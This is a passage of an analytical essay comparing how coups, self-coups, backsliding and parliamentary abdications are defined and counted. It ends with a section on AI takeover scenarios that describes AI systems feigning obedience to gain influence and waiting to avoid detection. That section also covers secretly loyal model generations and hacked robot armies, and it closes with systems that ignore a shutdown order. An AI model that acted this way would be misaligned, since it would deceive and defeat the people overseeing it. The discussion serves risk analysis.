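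The Cline Center's *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022) uses a much broader definition. The Center, a research institute at the University of Illinois, counts organised attempts by people inside or outside government, includes self-coups, and lists conspiracies that never led to action. The target can be any branch of national government. Marshall and Marshall's *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015* (2016) gives another definition, as does the data appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* (2017), which recodes Powell and Thyne's events by a stricter rule.

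| Dataset | Who must act | Target | When it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | Soldiers or other elites within the state | Chief executive | The plotters hold power for at least seven days |
| Cline Center | Any organised group or person | Executive or the top of another branch | They seize or remove the target's authority |
| Marshall and Marshall | A faction of the ruling or political elite | Executive authority and office | Leadership and policies change substantially |
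| *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* | At least one serving member of the military or security forces | Leader of the regime | The leader loses power during the event |

Plotters in the Soviet Union deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991. The coup failed under Powell and Thyne's seven-day rule, which they admit is "somewhat arbitrary", but it would count as a success under a literal reading of the Cline Center's rule. Powell and Thyne considered counting a coup as successful only if the plotters installed a government of their choice. They decided against this because coders rarely know what plotters want, and because some plotters, like those in Mauritania in 2005, arrange elections and bar themselves from standing.

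Even researchers who start from the same list can disagree. Powell and Thyne cite the 1994 assassination of President Habyarimana of Rwanda as a killing that was not a coup, because the assassins came from outside the government. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* lists him as the leader ousted in a successful coup that April. It also counts two coups in Congo-Brazzaville in August 1968 as one.

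Together, these differences change the count substantially. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026, of which 472 succeeded, 408 failed and 281 were conspiracies. Excluding the conspiracies leaves 880. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes*, which defines a coup much as Powell and Thyne do, counts more than 490 since 1950. The Cline Center's five extra years probably explain little of the gap.

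A count can also grow without any new coups. The Cline Center's list gained 186 events between December 2022 and February 2026. According to its version history, 66 of them came from re-examining events that Powell and Thyne had discarded, and 47 came from examining the Colpus dataset.

The Center's definition has also changed. According to PolitiFact, in 2013 it covered only the removal or displacement of the executive. Under the current wording, the Center classified the storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 as an attempted coup because the target was Congress's power to certify the election. It labels the event both an attempted dissident coup and an attempted self-coup because different participants were doing different things. Under Powell and Thyne's definition, the event would probably not be a coup, since the attackers wanted to keep the sitting president in office.

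In August 2026, soldiers in Niger fought forces loyal to the ruling junta for about a day, until the loyalists, with help from Russian troops, drove them back. The Associated Press called this a mutiny in Asadu's *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026), while Deutsche Welle called it a failed coup in Cascais and Barry's *Niger's failed coup exposes cracks in the military* (2026). Powell and Thyne tentatively recorded it as a coup attempt. Under their rule, the classification depends on whether the soldiers were trying to remove the head of the junta, and the fighting alone does not establish that they were.

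### When the label decides whether aid continues

Section 7008 of the US foreign aid appropriations law bars direct assistance to a foreign government after a military coup or decree deposes its duly elected head, unless officials invoke a national security waiver. This rule is narrower than any of the research definitions. If the soldiers in Niger had succeeded in August 2026, researchers would have recorded a coup, but Section 7008 would not have applied because the junta was unelected. The rule would not cover Boc's resignation either, because the military played no part in it.

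Officials also have less time than researchers. The Council on Foreign Relations advises them to send the secretary of state a memo, three to seven days after a crisis begins, on whether the restrictions apply. Under Powell and Thyne's rule, researchers must wait seven days to establish whether a coup has succeeded. The Council warns that declaring a coup too early can turn a shaky attempt into a completed coup, while declaring it late or not at all can suggest that the United States accepts the result.

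The US government may therefore avoid the word "coup" even when its officials agree on what happened, because by using it they could lose access to a military base or influence over the new rulers. A researcher who coded coups from official statements would tend to miss those in countries whose cooperation the US most wanted to keep.

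## Historical losses of power that break no rule

A coup has a date and usually a culprit. But citizens can also lose power when a president extends his own term, a government weakens the courts through ordinary legislation, or a parliament votes to give its powers away. Researchers who try to count such losses have to decide how large and how visible a change must be before they record it.

### Leaders who overstay

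The usual example of a self-coup, an unlawful extension of power by a sitting leader, is Peru in 1992, when President Alberto Fujimori dissolved Congress, suspended the constitution and ruled by decree. Following that example, many definitions focus on the growth of a leader's power. Zhu (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, focuses instead on time in office, and counts a case only if the incumbent stays beyond the original limit by "extra-constitutional means". Zhu reasons that a coup shortens a term, so its counterpart should lengthen one, and that time is easier to measure than power. Zhu also argues that leaders would have no reason to gather power they must soon hand to a successor. This argument is weaker, since a leader may want to use the power while still in office.

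This definition excludes most of the 279 cases in the Incumbent Takeover dataset, which lists cases of executives reducing the constraints on their power. Zhu dropped 229 of them because the leader had not tried to extend his tenure. The remaining 50, plus 33 that Zhu found elsewhere, make up the 83 attempts between 1945 and 2023.

The definition also affects the date assigned to a case. Fujimori's closure of Congress in 1992 does not count by itself, so Peru's self-coup enters the data only with the 1993 constitution, which let him run again.

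| Method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Allowing re-election | 37 | 26 |
| Removing term limits | 10 | 10 |
| Declaring the leader president for life | 7 | 7 |
| Delaying elections | 5 | 5 |
| One-time extension | 5 | 4 |
| Changing the length of a term | 5 | 4 |
| Moving supreme authority to a new office | 4 | 2 |
| Refusing election results | 3 | 0 |
| Installing a figurehead | 3 | 3 |
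| Cancelling elections | 3 | 3 |
| Rigging elections | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 83 | 64 |

In at least 57 of these attempts, the leader worked by changing the rules on terms, often through a legislature, a court or a referendum. Zhu includes such cases even when every step was formally legal, arguing that they defeat the purpose of a term limit and mainly benefit the person in office. The dataset therefore contains both Fernando Henrique Cardoso of Brazil, who gained the right to a second term, won it and then left, and François Duvalier of Haiti, who declared himself president for life in 1964. Requiring a breach of law would exclude Cardoso and probably many others.

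Some of the rules are hard to apply consistently. Zhu treats a vote share above 90 percent as evidence of a rigged election, citing President Teodoro Obiang of Equatorial Guinea, who has taken more than 95 percent since 1996. Yet the data contain only one case of rigging, which failed. Zhu either filed leaders like Obiang under other methods or did not apply the rule throughout. The thesis is also inconsistent about leaders who refused to accept defeat, giving one success in four attempts in the text and none in three in the table.

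The total has also changed. What appears to be an earlier draft by Zhu lists 110 attempts and 87 successes up to 2024. In that draft, leaders who extended their rule by self-coup lasted longer than those who came to power in a coup. In the final thesis, that difference is no longer statistically significant, and the type of regime matters more. Zhu also changed the analysis, for example by leaving out leaders who lasted less than 180 days, so it is unclear how much of the change in results comes from the new count.

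### Why exit data miss them

When a leader stays in office, coders have no exit to record. A list of entries and exits shows Fujimori with one spell in office, from his election in 1990 to his flight to Japan in 2000, and records nothing in between. Carlos Menem of Argentina had the constitution changed so that he could stand again in 1995, but his entry looks the same as that of any other president who served two terms and left office.

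To find these cases, a researcher needs to know when each leader was due to leave under the rules in force when he took office. Exit data do not include that date, but Zhu's dataset records something close to it, the date the extended term began.

Zhu's draft cites a count of 245 leaders removed by coups between 1950 and 2024, so adding the 64 successful self-coups would raise the number of irregular outcomes by about a quarter. Self-coup attempts are also more concentrated in democracies, where Zhu places 30 of the 83 (36 percent), compared with 20 percent of coup attempts. A forecaster who used only data on coups would therefore tend to underestimate the danger to democracies relative to dictatorships.

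### Backsliding by lawful steps

Most of the 229 cases that Zhu set aside are what political scientists call democratic backsliding. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) uses the term for any state-led weakening of the institutions that sustain an existing democracy, and distinguishes six forms.

| Form | What happens | Trend since the Cold War |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended coup | Soldiers or other elites oust the executive and set no date for elections | Falling |
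| Executive coup | An elected leader suspends the constitution in one sweep | Falling |
| Election-day fraud | Officials stuff ballot boxes or falsify the count | Falling |
| Promissory coup | Plotters oust an elected government and promise a better democracy | Growing share of successful coups |
| Executive aggrandizement | An elected leader weakens checks on his power one at a time | More common |
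| Strategic manipulation of elections | Incumbents tilt the contest long before polling day | Rising |

Bermeo and Zhu report opposite trends in self-coups, but both can be right because they define the term differently. Bermeo counts leaders who suspend the constitution, and found five of these executive coups in the 1990s but only one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger. Zhu counts leaders who outstay their terms, usually by amending the constitution, and reports that self-coups have become notably more frequent since 2000.

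Executive aggrandizement most closely fits a definition of loss without rule-breaking. Nobody replaces the leader, and each change is either put to a vote or lawfully decreed by a freely elected official. Bermeo's main example is Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, whose party won the 2002 election and increased its share of the vote in 2007 and 2011. In 2004 the government revised the penal code to let prosecutors charge journalists for discussing subjects the authorities considered controversial. A 2010 referendum approved about two dozen constitutional changes, which among other things let the president name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law gave the justice minister power over the body that appoints and disciplines judges, and within six months more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts.

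It is hard to say which of these laws ended judicial independence. Democracies often change how they appoint judges, and Bermeo accepts that some of the Turkish reforms also reduced the influence of soldiers and officials whose own democratic credentials were poor. In Ecuador, 82 percent of voters backed President Rafael Correa's proposal for a constitutional assembly in 2007. The assembly then sent the sitting Congress into permanent recess and took over its work. Correa's three elected predecessors had all been forced out of office early, so it was at least understandable that he wanted to weaken the institutions that could remove him.

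Bermeo was fairly optimistic that such changes are easier to reverse than coups, because elections and some civic freedoms survive. One of her examples was Venezuela, where the opposition had just won a legislative supermajority in late 2015. But an opposition can win back seats without regaining the power that used to come with them, and *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) places Venezuela among the least democratic countries in the world.

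### When Hungary's decline began

The erosion of democracy in Hungary can be given widely different start dates. Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party and its Christian Democratic allies won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, which let them change the constitution without any other party's votes. They adopted a new constitution in 2011 and then fundamentally changed the electoral laws (Filippov, 2020, *HUNGARY*). They won two-thirds majorities again in 2014 and 2018. Over the decade they also took control of public media and, through friendly businessmen, much of the private media.

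Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' freedoms, has downgraded Hungary in two separate ratings. According to InsightHungary's news report *Freedom House* (2020), one rating classed Hungary as a "consolidated democracy" as late as 2014, one category lower from 2015 to 2019, and as a "hybrid regime" in 2020. *Dismantling Democracy*, an essay on Orbán's rule, reports that the other rating moved Hungary from Free to Partly Free in 2019.

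| What has to happen for the decline to have begun | Year |
|---|---|
| One party can change the constitution alone | 2010 |
| It adopts a new constitution | 2011 |
| Hungary stops being a consolidated democracy | 2015 |
| Hungary stops being Free | 2019 |
| Hungary stops being a democracy | 2020 |

The last three dates are the years the reports were published, and the reports mostly describe the year before. Two researchers can therefore date the same case a year apart if one uses the publication date and the other uses the date of the events.

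The earliest threshold is too sensitive, because winning a large majority is not in itself an abuse, and many governments with the votes to rewrite a constitution leave it alone. The last threshold probably comes too late to serve as a warning, since the laws that mattered were years old by then. The thresholds in between depend on where an organisation happens to set its cutoffs. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2020* (2020) gave Hungary 70 points out of 100, the same as the year before, while its *Nations in Transit 2020* (2020) concluded that Hungary was no longer a democracy. A country can change category after a small change in its score, or stay in the same category while its score moves for years.

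Hungarians could still vote against the government, and *Nations in Transit* also reports that the opposition had unexpected electoral success in 2019. Dating the loss of control, rather than the decline in democratic quality, would require evidence of when elections could no longer change who governed, which a rating category does not provide.

### Has democracy declined worldwide?

Democratic decline is even harder to date for an average of all countries than for one country. V-Dem, a research project based in Gothenburg, asks thousands of country experts to score specific features of politics, such as media censorship, and combines the scores into indices. In the latest edition, Nord and colleagues report that 44 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2025 and 18 more democratic. The average country's score had fallen 10 percent from its 2012 peak, to about the level of 1995. Weighted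 by population, the average had fallen 30 percent from its 2003 peak, to the level of 1978. The 17-year difference between these results comes from the weighting, which counts India about a thousand times as much as Timor-Leste.

Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), questioned whether the decline is real. The evidence for it came mostly from expert judgment, so they looked at facts that require less interpretation. The rate at which ruling parties lose elections had stayed roughly flat since the late 1990s. Winners' shares of votes and seats had, if anything, gone down. Of the 234 leaders who reached a term limit between 2000 and 2018, 60 seriously tried to evade it and 34 succeeded, with no clear trend. More journalists had been jailed since about 2000, but fewer had been murdered since about 2008.

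These term-limit figures are hard to reconcile with Zhu's. In the data Little and Meng used, every attempt came from an authoritarian or hybrid regime, while Zhu places more than a third of self-coups in democracies. Zhu's longer period may explain part of the difference. The rest probably comes from how each source classifies regimes that are neither clearly democratic nor clearly autocratic, where leaders most often try to overstay.

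Little and Meng offer two explanations for the gap between expert scores and election results, and think both may be partly true. Leaders may have switched to subtler methods that simple factual measures do not capture, or the experts may have become stricter, perhaps because the news is full of stories about democratic decline. In their model, the change in the average score equals the real change plus any change in a bias that all the experts share. Comparing experts with one another cannot reveal a shared bias, because it shifts all their scores together.

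V-Dem's reply, *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, 2024), argues that if general pessimism were lowering the scores, most countries' scores should have fallen. But from 2012 to 2022 only 32 countries clearly declined, 11 clearly improved and more than 100 showed no significant change. The declines were also concentrated in freedom of expression and the treatment of civil society, while indicators of elections were among the least affected. Experts who had grown stricter might also be expected to go back and lower their old scores, but fewer than 1.4 percent changed any earlier score in 2019 or later, and those who did showed no tendency towards pessimism.

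These tests make a crude version of the bias unlikely. They are less effective at ruling out a bias that affects only countries in the news or only vague questions. People also seldom revise old answers, even when their standards have changed. Knutsen and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical model probably could not correct for experts who all became stricter at once.

Their criticisms of the alternative are stronger. Coding facts that look objective still takes judgment, and in one election dataset that Little and Meng rely on, two coders agreed on average 83 percent of the time. Some of the facts are also misleading. Correa abolished term limits in order to stay, while Erdoğan adopted them as part of a reform that centralised power, so a measure that scores term limits favourably would have counted the change in Turkey as an improvement. The index that Little and Meng built to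 summarise their evidence also lacked at least a quarter of its indicators in 43 percent of country-years.

A third group, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, tried to combine the two approaches in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024). They trained a statistical model on data from before 2000, when few people were talking about backsliding, to relate 26 observable features, such as vote shares and changes of government, to the scores in three established indices. They then used the model to predict what each index would have shown after 2000 if experts had kept to their old standards.

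| Index, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Published peak | Published fall by 2022 | Predicted peak | Predicted fall by 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem's index of electoral democracy | 2012 | 0.037 | 2017 | 0.011 |
| Freedom House | 2005 | 0.060 | 2017 | 0.011 |
| Polity2 | 2015 | 0.005 (by 2018) | 2016 | 0.022 |

Judged by observable facts, there was a decline, but it started later and was smaller than V-Dem's and Freedom House's scores suggest. The gap is especially large for Freedom House. Weitzel and colleagues note that Freedom House reworded questions and increased its analysts from 14 to 23 around 2006, when its scores began to fall. Some of the decline in its scores may therefore reflect these changes in method.

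The model also has a weakness, because it assumes that a given election result indicates as much about a country's democracy now as it did in the twentieth century. If rulers have learned to keep elections orderly while weakening the rest of the democratic system, its predictions will be too favourable. Hungary and Turkey are among the countries it rates much more favourably than the experts do. Most people who have followed those two countries would probably side with the experts, as Little and Meng do on Hungary.

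Other replies divided along similar lines. Freedom House's response, *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, attributes the disagreement to the narrower range of indicators that Little and Meng used. Treisman (2024), in *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety*, agrees with Little and Meng that the objective evidence shows a more limited problem than many people believe. Replacing the experts with AI language models does not settle the disagreement either. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (2025) tested two models on V-Dem's questions and found that they mostly matched the experts, but where they differed, one was consistently harsher and the other consistently more lenient.

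Little and Meng, in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), point out that none of their critics disputes the election figures. They ask why leaders are not staying in power longer if they have weakened so many rights. One possibility they raise is that voters punish leaders who try to weaken rights. Another answer is that the loss can be real before it affects an election. Nord and colleagues report that their measure of legislative constraints on the US president fell by a third in 2025, the worst fall of any part of their index, while the electoral parts stayed stable.

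The expert-coded decline, which Little and Meng could fairly describe as within the margin of error, has grown since the exchange. According to Nord and colleagues, the fall from the 2012 peak has been statistically significant since 2020, even when every country counts equally. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, though the margin of error does not account for a bias shared by all the experts. Democracy has probably declined modestly in the average country and more in several very large ones, mainly in ways that a record of election winners would not show.

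### Parliaments that surrender by vote

A parliament that votes to hand over its powers does so in public, on a known date, and often by the required majority, whereas an erosion of power has no single central decision. Ivan Ermakoff's *Ruling Oneself Out* (2008) studies two such votes, which he calls collective abdications.

On 23 March 1933 the German parliament, the Reichstag, passed the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94, with only the Social Democrats voting against. The act let Adolf Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament for four years, including laws that departed from the constitution. On 10 July 1940, less than three weeks after France signed an armistice with Germany, the two chambers of the French parliament met in Vichy and voted by 569 to 80 to give Marshal Philippe Pétain's government full powers to write a new constitution.

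The threats in Germany were plain. The government had suspended civil liberties after the Reichstag fire in February. It had arrested Communist members or driven them into hiding, so none of the 81 could vote, and 26 Social Democrats were also absent. Nazi stormtroopers stood in and around the opera house where the members met. The threat in France was less direct. Léon Blum, a former prime minister who voted no, later spoke of fascist gangs in the streets of Vichy, and of French troops and the German army nearby, at Clermont-Ferrand and Moulins.

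The German bill needed a two-thirds majority, and the government had both the absence of 109 members and the consent of the Catholic Centre Party, either of which would have been enough to pass it. If all the absent members had attended and voted no, the bill would still have received 444 of 647 votes, or nearly 69 percent. If they had stayed away and the Centre's 73 members had voted no, it would have received about 69 percent of the votes cast. With the absentees present and the Centre opposed, it would have fallen to about 57 percent and failed.

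Ermakoff considers three familiar explanations for that consent: the legislators were coerced, they miscalculated, or they secretly shared the new rulers' ideas. He finds each incomplete or misleading. Coercion clearly mattered, but the Social Democrats were in more danger than the Centre Party and voted no. The Centre's chairman, Ludwig Kaas, had obtained spoken assurances from Hitler and expected them in writing, but the letter had not arrived when the party voted. Some members may have believed it would come. A minority around the former chancellor Heinrich Brüning distrusted the promises and opposed the bill inside the party, but then voted for it with the rest.

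Ermakoff's own explanation is that the members were watching one another. Refusing alone was dangerous and would achieve nothing, while refusing in a large group was safer and might work. Each member's choice therefore depended on what he expected the others to do, and in a crisis nobody was sure. Ermakoff describes several ways people in this position fall into line. They may follow those who commit first, sound out the colleagues they happen to talk to and assume the rest feel the same, or take a public event, such as a speech by a respected leader, as a sign of what everyone will do.

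Suppose that in a parliament of 100, ten members will vote against a bill regardless of what others do, another 30 will vote no if they expect at least 20 others to, and another 30 will if they expect at least 40 others to. If everyone expects only the first ten to vote no, only those ten do, and the bill passes easily. If everyone expects 40 others to vote no, 70 members do, and the bill fails. The members' opinions and the threats they face are the same in both cases, so the difference in outcome comes from their expectations.

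The French votes fit this account fairly well. On 9 July the two chambers voted separately on whether to revise the constitution, and only four members across both opposed it. A day later, 80 voted against giving Pétain full powers. The questions were different, since a member could want a new constitution without wanting Pétain to write it. But a member looking for signs of resistance in the first result would have seen almost none. Those who might have organised resistance also had little opportunity. Several prominent opponents of the armistice had sailed for North Africa on the liner *Massilia*, and when the deputy Vincent Badie tried to speak against the bill, others stopped him from reaching the platform.

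Much of what is known about the members' thinking comes from memoirs and testimony given after the regimes had fallen, when anyone who had voted yes had good reason to stress confusion and fear. Both cases were also chosen because the parliament surrendered, so they can show how a surrender happens but not how often threatened parliaments refuse.

A lopsided vote is therefore weak evidence of what the voters wanted. The 444 and the 569 voters included supporters, frightened opponents and people who would have voted the other way if they had thought enough colleagues would join them. A coder who infers free consent from the size of a majority will misclassify such cases in the conditions where majorities are largest.

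### Telling delegation from abdication

Parliaments often hand over powers, usually without anyone losing control. Germany had passed enabling acts before 1933. One, passed in December 1923 during the hyperinflation, let the cabinet issue emergency decrees. It expired after about ten weeks and barred departures from the constitution. The cabinet had to consult a 15-member committee before issuing a decree, and had to repeal any decree if the Reichstag asked. Comparing that law with the votes of 1933 and 1940 suggests four tests.

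| Test | Germany, December 1923 | Germany, March 1933 | France, July 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did members know what they were giving away? | Largely | In part; they relied on unwritten assurances | In part; the new constitution did not yet exist |
| Were they free to refuse? | Mostly | No | Doubtful |
| Could they still oversee its use? | Yes, through a committee | No | No |
| Could they take it back? | Yes | On paper only | No |

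Informed consent means that the people giving up a power know its extent, who will hold it and for how long. It doesn't require them to predict everything the recipient will do, since no delegation could meet that standard. The French members could read the bill but not the new constitution. The bill promised that the nation would ratify the constitution, but the ratification never took place.

The absence of coercion is hard to judge because politics always involves pressure. A chancellor who threatens an early election is using an ordinary constitutional power, but a government that has arrested some of the members is coercing the legislature. The most practical approach is to code acts that others can check, such as arrests, bans and armed men in the chamber, and not how frightened each member was. Even the 1923 law does not fully meet this standard, since the army had banned the Communist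 Party two weeks before the vote.

Oversight and revocation depend on what happens after the vote, so a coder may have to wait before judging them. The Enabling Act kept the Reichstag in existence and was due to lapse after four years. By mid-July 1933, however, the Nazi Party was the only legal party, and the Reichstag that renewed the act in 1937 had no opposition members. In France, Pétain made himself head of state on 11 July, the day after the vote, and adjourned the chambers until he chose to recall them. A right to revoke is therefore of little use unless the body that holds it can still meet, contains people who might want to use it, and can expect to be obeyed.

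The tests can produce different results for the same case, and recording each result is more useful than adding them up. A transfer that fails on coercion is closer to a seizure of power, even if it was put to a vote and followed every legal form. One that passes on consent and coercion but later fails on revocation began as a delegation but did not remain one, and the loss should be dated to when the power could no longer be taken back. Ecuador's voters freely approved a constitutional assembly in 2007, but it is much less clear whether they had also agreed to what it did to Congress.

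Menem obtained his second term as Argentina's president through a constitutional change that Zhu counts as a successful self-coup. Argentina's institutions could still constrain him afterwards, which is what matters most for recovery. In 1999 he argued that his first term should not count, so that he could run for a third, but the Supreme Court unanimously refused, and he left office that year.

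## AI scenarios in which power is seized

No AI system has taken power from a government, so researchers study the possibility by writing scenarios. Scenarios can show how an outcome might come about and which assumptions it depends on, but they don't provide the observed cases and years of exposure needed to calculate a frequency.

Adding detail makes a scenario more vivid but less likely. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance given the ones before, the whole scenario has about an 11 percent chance. The outcome could be more likely than that, since other scenarios may also lead to it. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* presents five scenarios that differ in how fast AI advances and whether one actor dominates its development. The Centre uses them to clarify these assumptions rather than to predict a single outcome.

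### Seven scenarios compared in 2021

In 2021 Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin compared seven prominent AI takeover scenarios. They define an AI takeover as a scenario in which AI systems make the most consequential decisions about the future and have goals that are undesirable by human standards. This doesn't require anyone to use force or break a law. The definition excludes a dictator who uses AI but makes the big decisions himself, and a benevolent AI system that overthrows every government.

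Three variables are enough to distinguish the seven scenarios: whether AI abilities jump suddenly, whether one system takes over or many do, and how the systems came to have the wrong goals. In outer misalignment, developers train a system on a bad objective, such as maximising production, and the system pursues that objective. In inner misalignment, the system learns a different goal during training, whatever the developers meant to reward.

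| Scenario | Sudden jump? | Systems | Misalignment | When people can no longer reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Yes | One | Outer or inner | When the system goes through an intelligence explosion |
| Flash economy | Yes | Several | Outer | By the second year, when people depend on the systems and cannot overcome their defences |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | No | Many | Outer | At no single point |
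| Another alignment failure story | No | Many | Outer | When the systems can take control without their sensors showing it |
| Production web | No | Many | Outer | When people cannot stop the systems from using up vital resources |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | No | Many | Inner | During a war, disaster or similar crisis |
| Soft takeoff | No | One | Outer or inner | When one system is far enough ahead to defeat all opposition |

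In the gradual scenarios with outer misalignment, the point of no return comes earlier if the systems' objective is worse. Systems whose objective is to make the world look good to human judges cannot seize control until they can manipulate what the judges see. Systems that only maximise output have no such constraint, so they can start using up drinking water as soon as people are too weak to stop them. Clarke and Martin expect these systems to cause more small accidents first, which would give people more warnings, though with less time before the point of no return.

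None of the three variables measures whether anyone broke a rule, so the comparison includes both outright seizures and the story of slow drift in part 1 of "What failure looks like", by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

Clarke also helped to run a survey that asked AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to judge how it had happened. On average, they gave a probability of 16 percent to a superintelligent system taking over, 18 percent to Christiano's slow drift, 16 percent to his part 2, 26 percent to war and misuse, and 25 percent to everything else. The survey counted war and misuse separately from AI takeover, so a respondent worried about a dictator armed with AI would probably have put that scenario under war and misuse. Because the survey assumed a catastrophe, the figures do not indicate how likely one is.

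### A single system takes over

The single-system takeover, familiar from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, begins in a world much like the present one. A developer builds a system that can make and carry out long-term plans. The system learns to do AI research, and its improvements make it better at finding further improvements. Researchers call this feedback an intelligence explosion. The system soon surpasses people at every task. Competition may have led the developer to skimp on safety, but the scenario does not require this.

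By then the system has a goal that its developers would not endorse. It probably understands what they wanted but is not motivated by it. Almost any large goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so the system works to gain power, and nobody can plan better than it can. Clarke and Martin doubt that the type of misalignment makes much practical difference. It might matter early in a system's development, when people could possibly bargain with the system if they understood its goal.

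Of the seven scenarios, this one looks most like a coup, because it has one culprit and eventually an open breach. The date is less clear. A coder following the coup datasets would use the day the system openly took over, but by Clarke and Martin's account the takeover became irreversible at the intelligence explosion, when the system may not yet have disobeyed anyone.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares a sudden AI takeover with the 1973 coup in Chile. Salvador Allende's coalition had raised its vote from 36 percent in 1970 to 44 percent in March 1973, yet six months later he could do little to stop the army from turning on him. The comparison fairly illustrates that popular support may not protect a government whose armed forces defect. It is less helpful in explaining how an AI system would get armed forces, since the Chilean coup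 was carried out entirely by people. The paper suggests that a sufficiently autonomous system could coordinate a similar event remotely.

In the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's "soft takeoff" scenario, one system among many buys more hardware, puts more effort into improving itself and pulls ahead until it can defeat all the others. It is unclear how big a lead it would need. In a note on the comparison, one of its two authors gives conflicting intuitions. Economic reasoning suggests that the system would need a substantial share of the world's output or computing power. But Adolf Hitler had a tiny share of the world's resources in 1920 and controlled much of Europe by 1940. Hitler also had millions of people willing to obey him, so his example is weak evidence about a system without such followers.

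### A cascade of automation failures

Part 2 of Christiano's "What failure looks like" describes a scenario with no single culprit. Over some years, companies and governments deploy many AI systems in areas such as policing, manufacturing and logistics. During training, the systems have picked up goals nobody intended, such as avoiding shutdown, and influence helps them reach those goals. While people can still switch off a disobedient system, obeying is the best way to gain influence, so the systems look reliable and people give them more to do.

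Then a crisis comes from outside, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Suppose an attack closes a large port. The systems that route cargo have never operated under such congestion and send ships to the wrong harbours. Fuel runs short, which puts the systems that manage deliveries and power plants in conditions that are also new to them, and some of those fail too. Each failure makes the shock larger, which helps cause the next failure.

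Some systems also use the confusion of a crisis to secure their own position. When the crisis ends, they are so sophisticated that people probably cannot remove them. This can happen before any intelligence explosion, because the systems only need to stop already overwhelmed people from taking back control. It would happen sooner if the systems had learned similar goals or were good at cooperating. Sufficiently capable systems might not need a crisis.

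A coder would have trouble saying who acted, because the first failures look like accidents and the later resistance looks hostile. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* starts instead with whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. This helps somewhat, since responders can test whether a shutdown works without knowing the systems' goals. But the taxonomy separates accidental from adversarial losses only when recovery is still possible, so a cascade that made recovery impossible would have no label for its cause.

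The years before the crisis might also look safe in incident records. If the systems can work out that people would notice and respond to a small act of disobedience, they have reason to wait. A lack of incidents would then be weak evidence that the systems were harmless, because it would be equally consistent with their waiting.

### Coups without human cooperation

Coups have always needed some soldiers to act, others to stay out of the way, and officials to accept new orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, April 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove the need for such human cooperation. The paper considers systems that surpass top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. It describes such systems as far beyond anything that existed when it was written.

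A leader could fill institutions with AI systems that obey only him. In one scenario from Forethought, an army buys AI-controlled robots during a confrontation with a rival power, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and his orders, but give no clear guidance on which comes first, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. Human soldiers might have refused, and Forethought considers such refusals a major reason why mature democracies rarely have military coups.

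The loyalty could also be secret. The chief executive of an AI company might order its AI systems to make the next generation loyal to him, and that generation to do the same to its successors, until the armed forces buy robots that run on one of these later generations, with the generals believing they are in command. The executive would need no accomplices in the army, or in the company either if AI had already replaced his researchers. Researchers have trained models to hide a goal until the models have a chance to act on it. Davidson and his coauthors described existing deception of this kind as basic and easy to discover, and accepted that detection will improve as well.

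Exclusive access to powerful AI would help a small group seize power even if the government had no robot soldiers. The group could use the AI to design and build weapons in secret, without the engineers and factory workers who might otherwise report it. If the army did have robots, the group could hack them. It would not need to control all of them, since a few battalions have been enough in past coups when they could keep other units from intervening.

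AI could also help plotters win cooperation from people. If most officers relied on the same AI adviser, plotters who controlled it could use it to tell them all at once that the coup already had broad support. In Ermakoff's account of the German and French parliaments, members gave in partly because they expected their colleagues to. The plotters would be using the adviser to create the same expectation among officers.

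Existing coding rules would classify these cases differently depending on who gave the order. A general who used loyal robots to remove the president would meet every definition of a coup. A president who used such robots to stay in office would have staged a self-coup, which Powell and Thyne exclude. They would probably also exclude the company executive, as an outsider to the state, while the Cline Center would count him. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds foreign enemies, who have an especially strong reason to hack an automated army because they can take control of it as well as disable it. Archigos would probably code such a takeover as removal by another state.

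The argument is convincing on why automation would weaken an old check on power, but less so on whether armies would deploy robots without replacing that check. Davidson and his coauthors expect armies to be cautious, but think competition or a crisis could rush them. They also think the risk could be made very low by safeguards such as buying from several suppliers and making sure no one person commands enough robots to stage a coup.

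The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an interview with Davidson, puts the likelihood of AI-enabled coups at 10 percent over 30 years, or about 0.35 percent a year if the risk were constant. In the data Beger and colleagues used, successful coups happened at a rate of 0.76 percent per country per year. The two figures are not comparable because the first is a judgement about something that has never happened, while the second comes from counting actual coups.

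### When a ruler depends on the AI that put him in power

Suppose a president orders AI-controlled troops to surround parliament, closes it, and replaces his ministers, officers and judges with AI systems. Five years later he still gives the orders, but the systems choose what information he sees, draft his options and carry out his decisions. No human staff could take over from them. When he orders the systems to shut down, they ignore him.

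| | Who began it | Who benefits | Who can still stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of the coup | President | President | President |
| Five years later | President | President, and perhaps the AI systems | President, as far as anyone knows |
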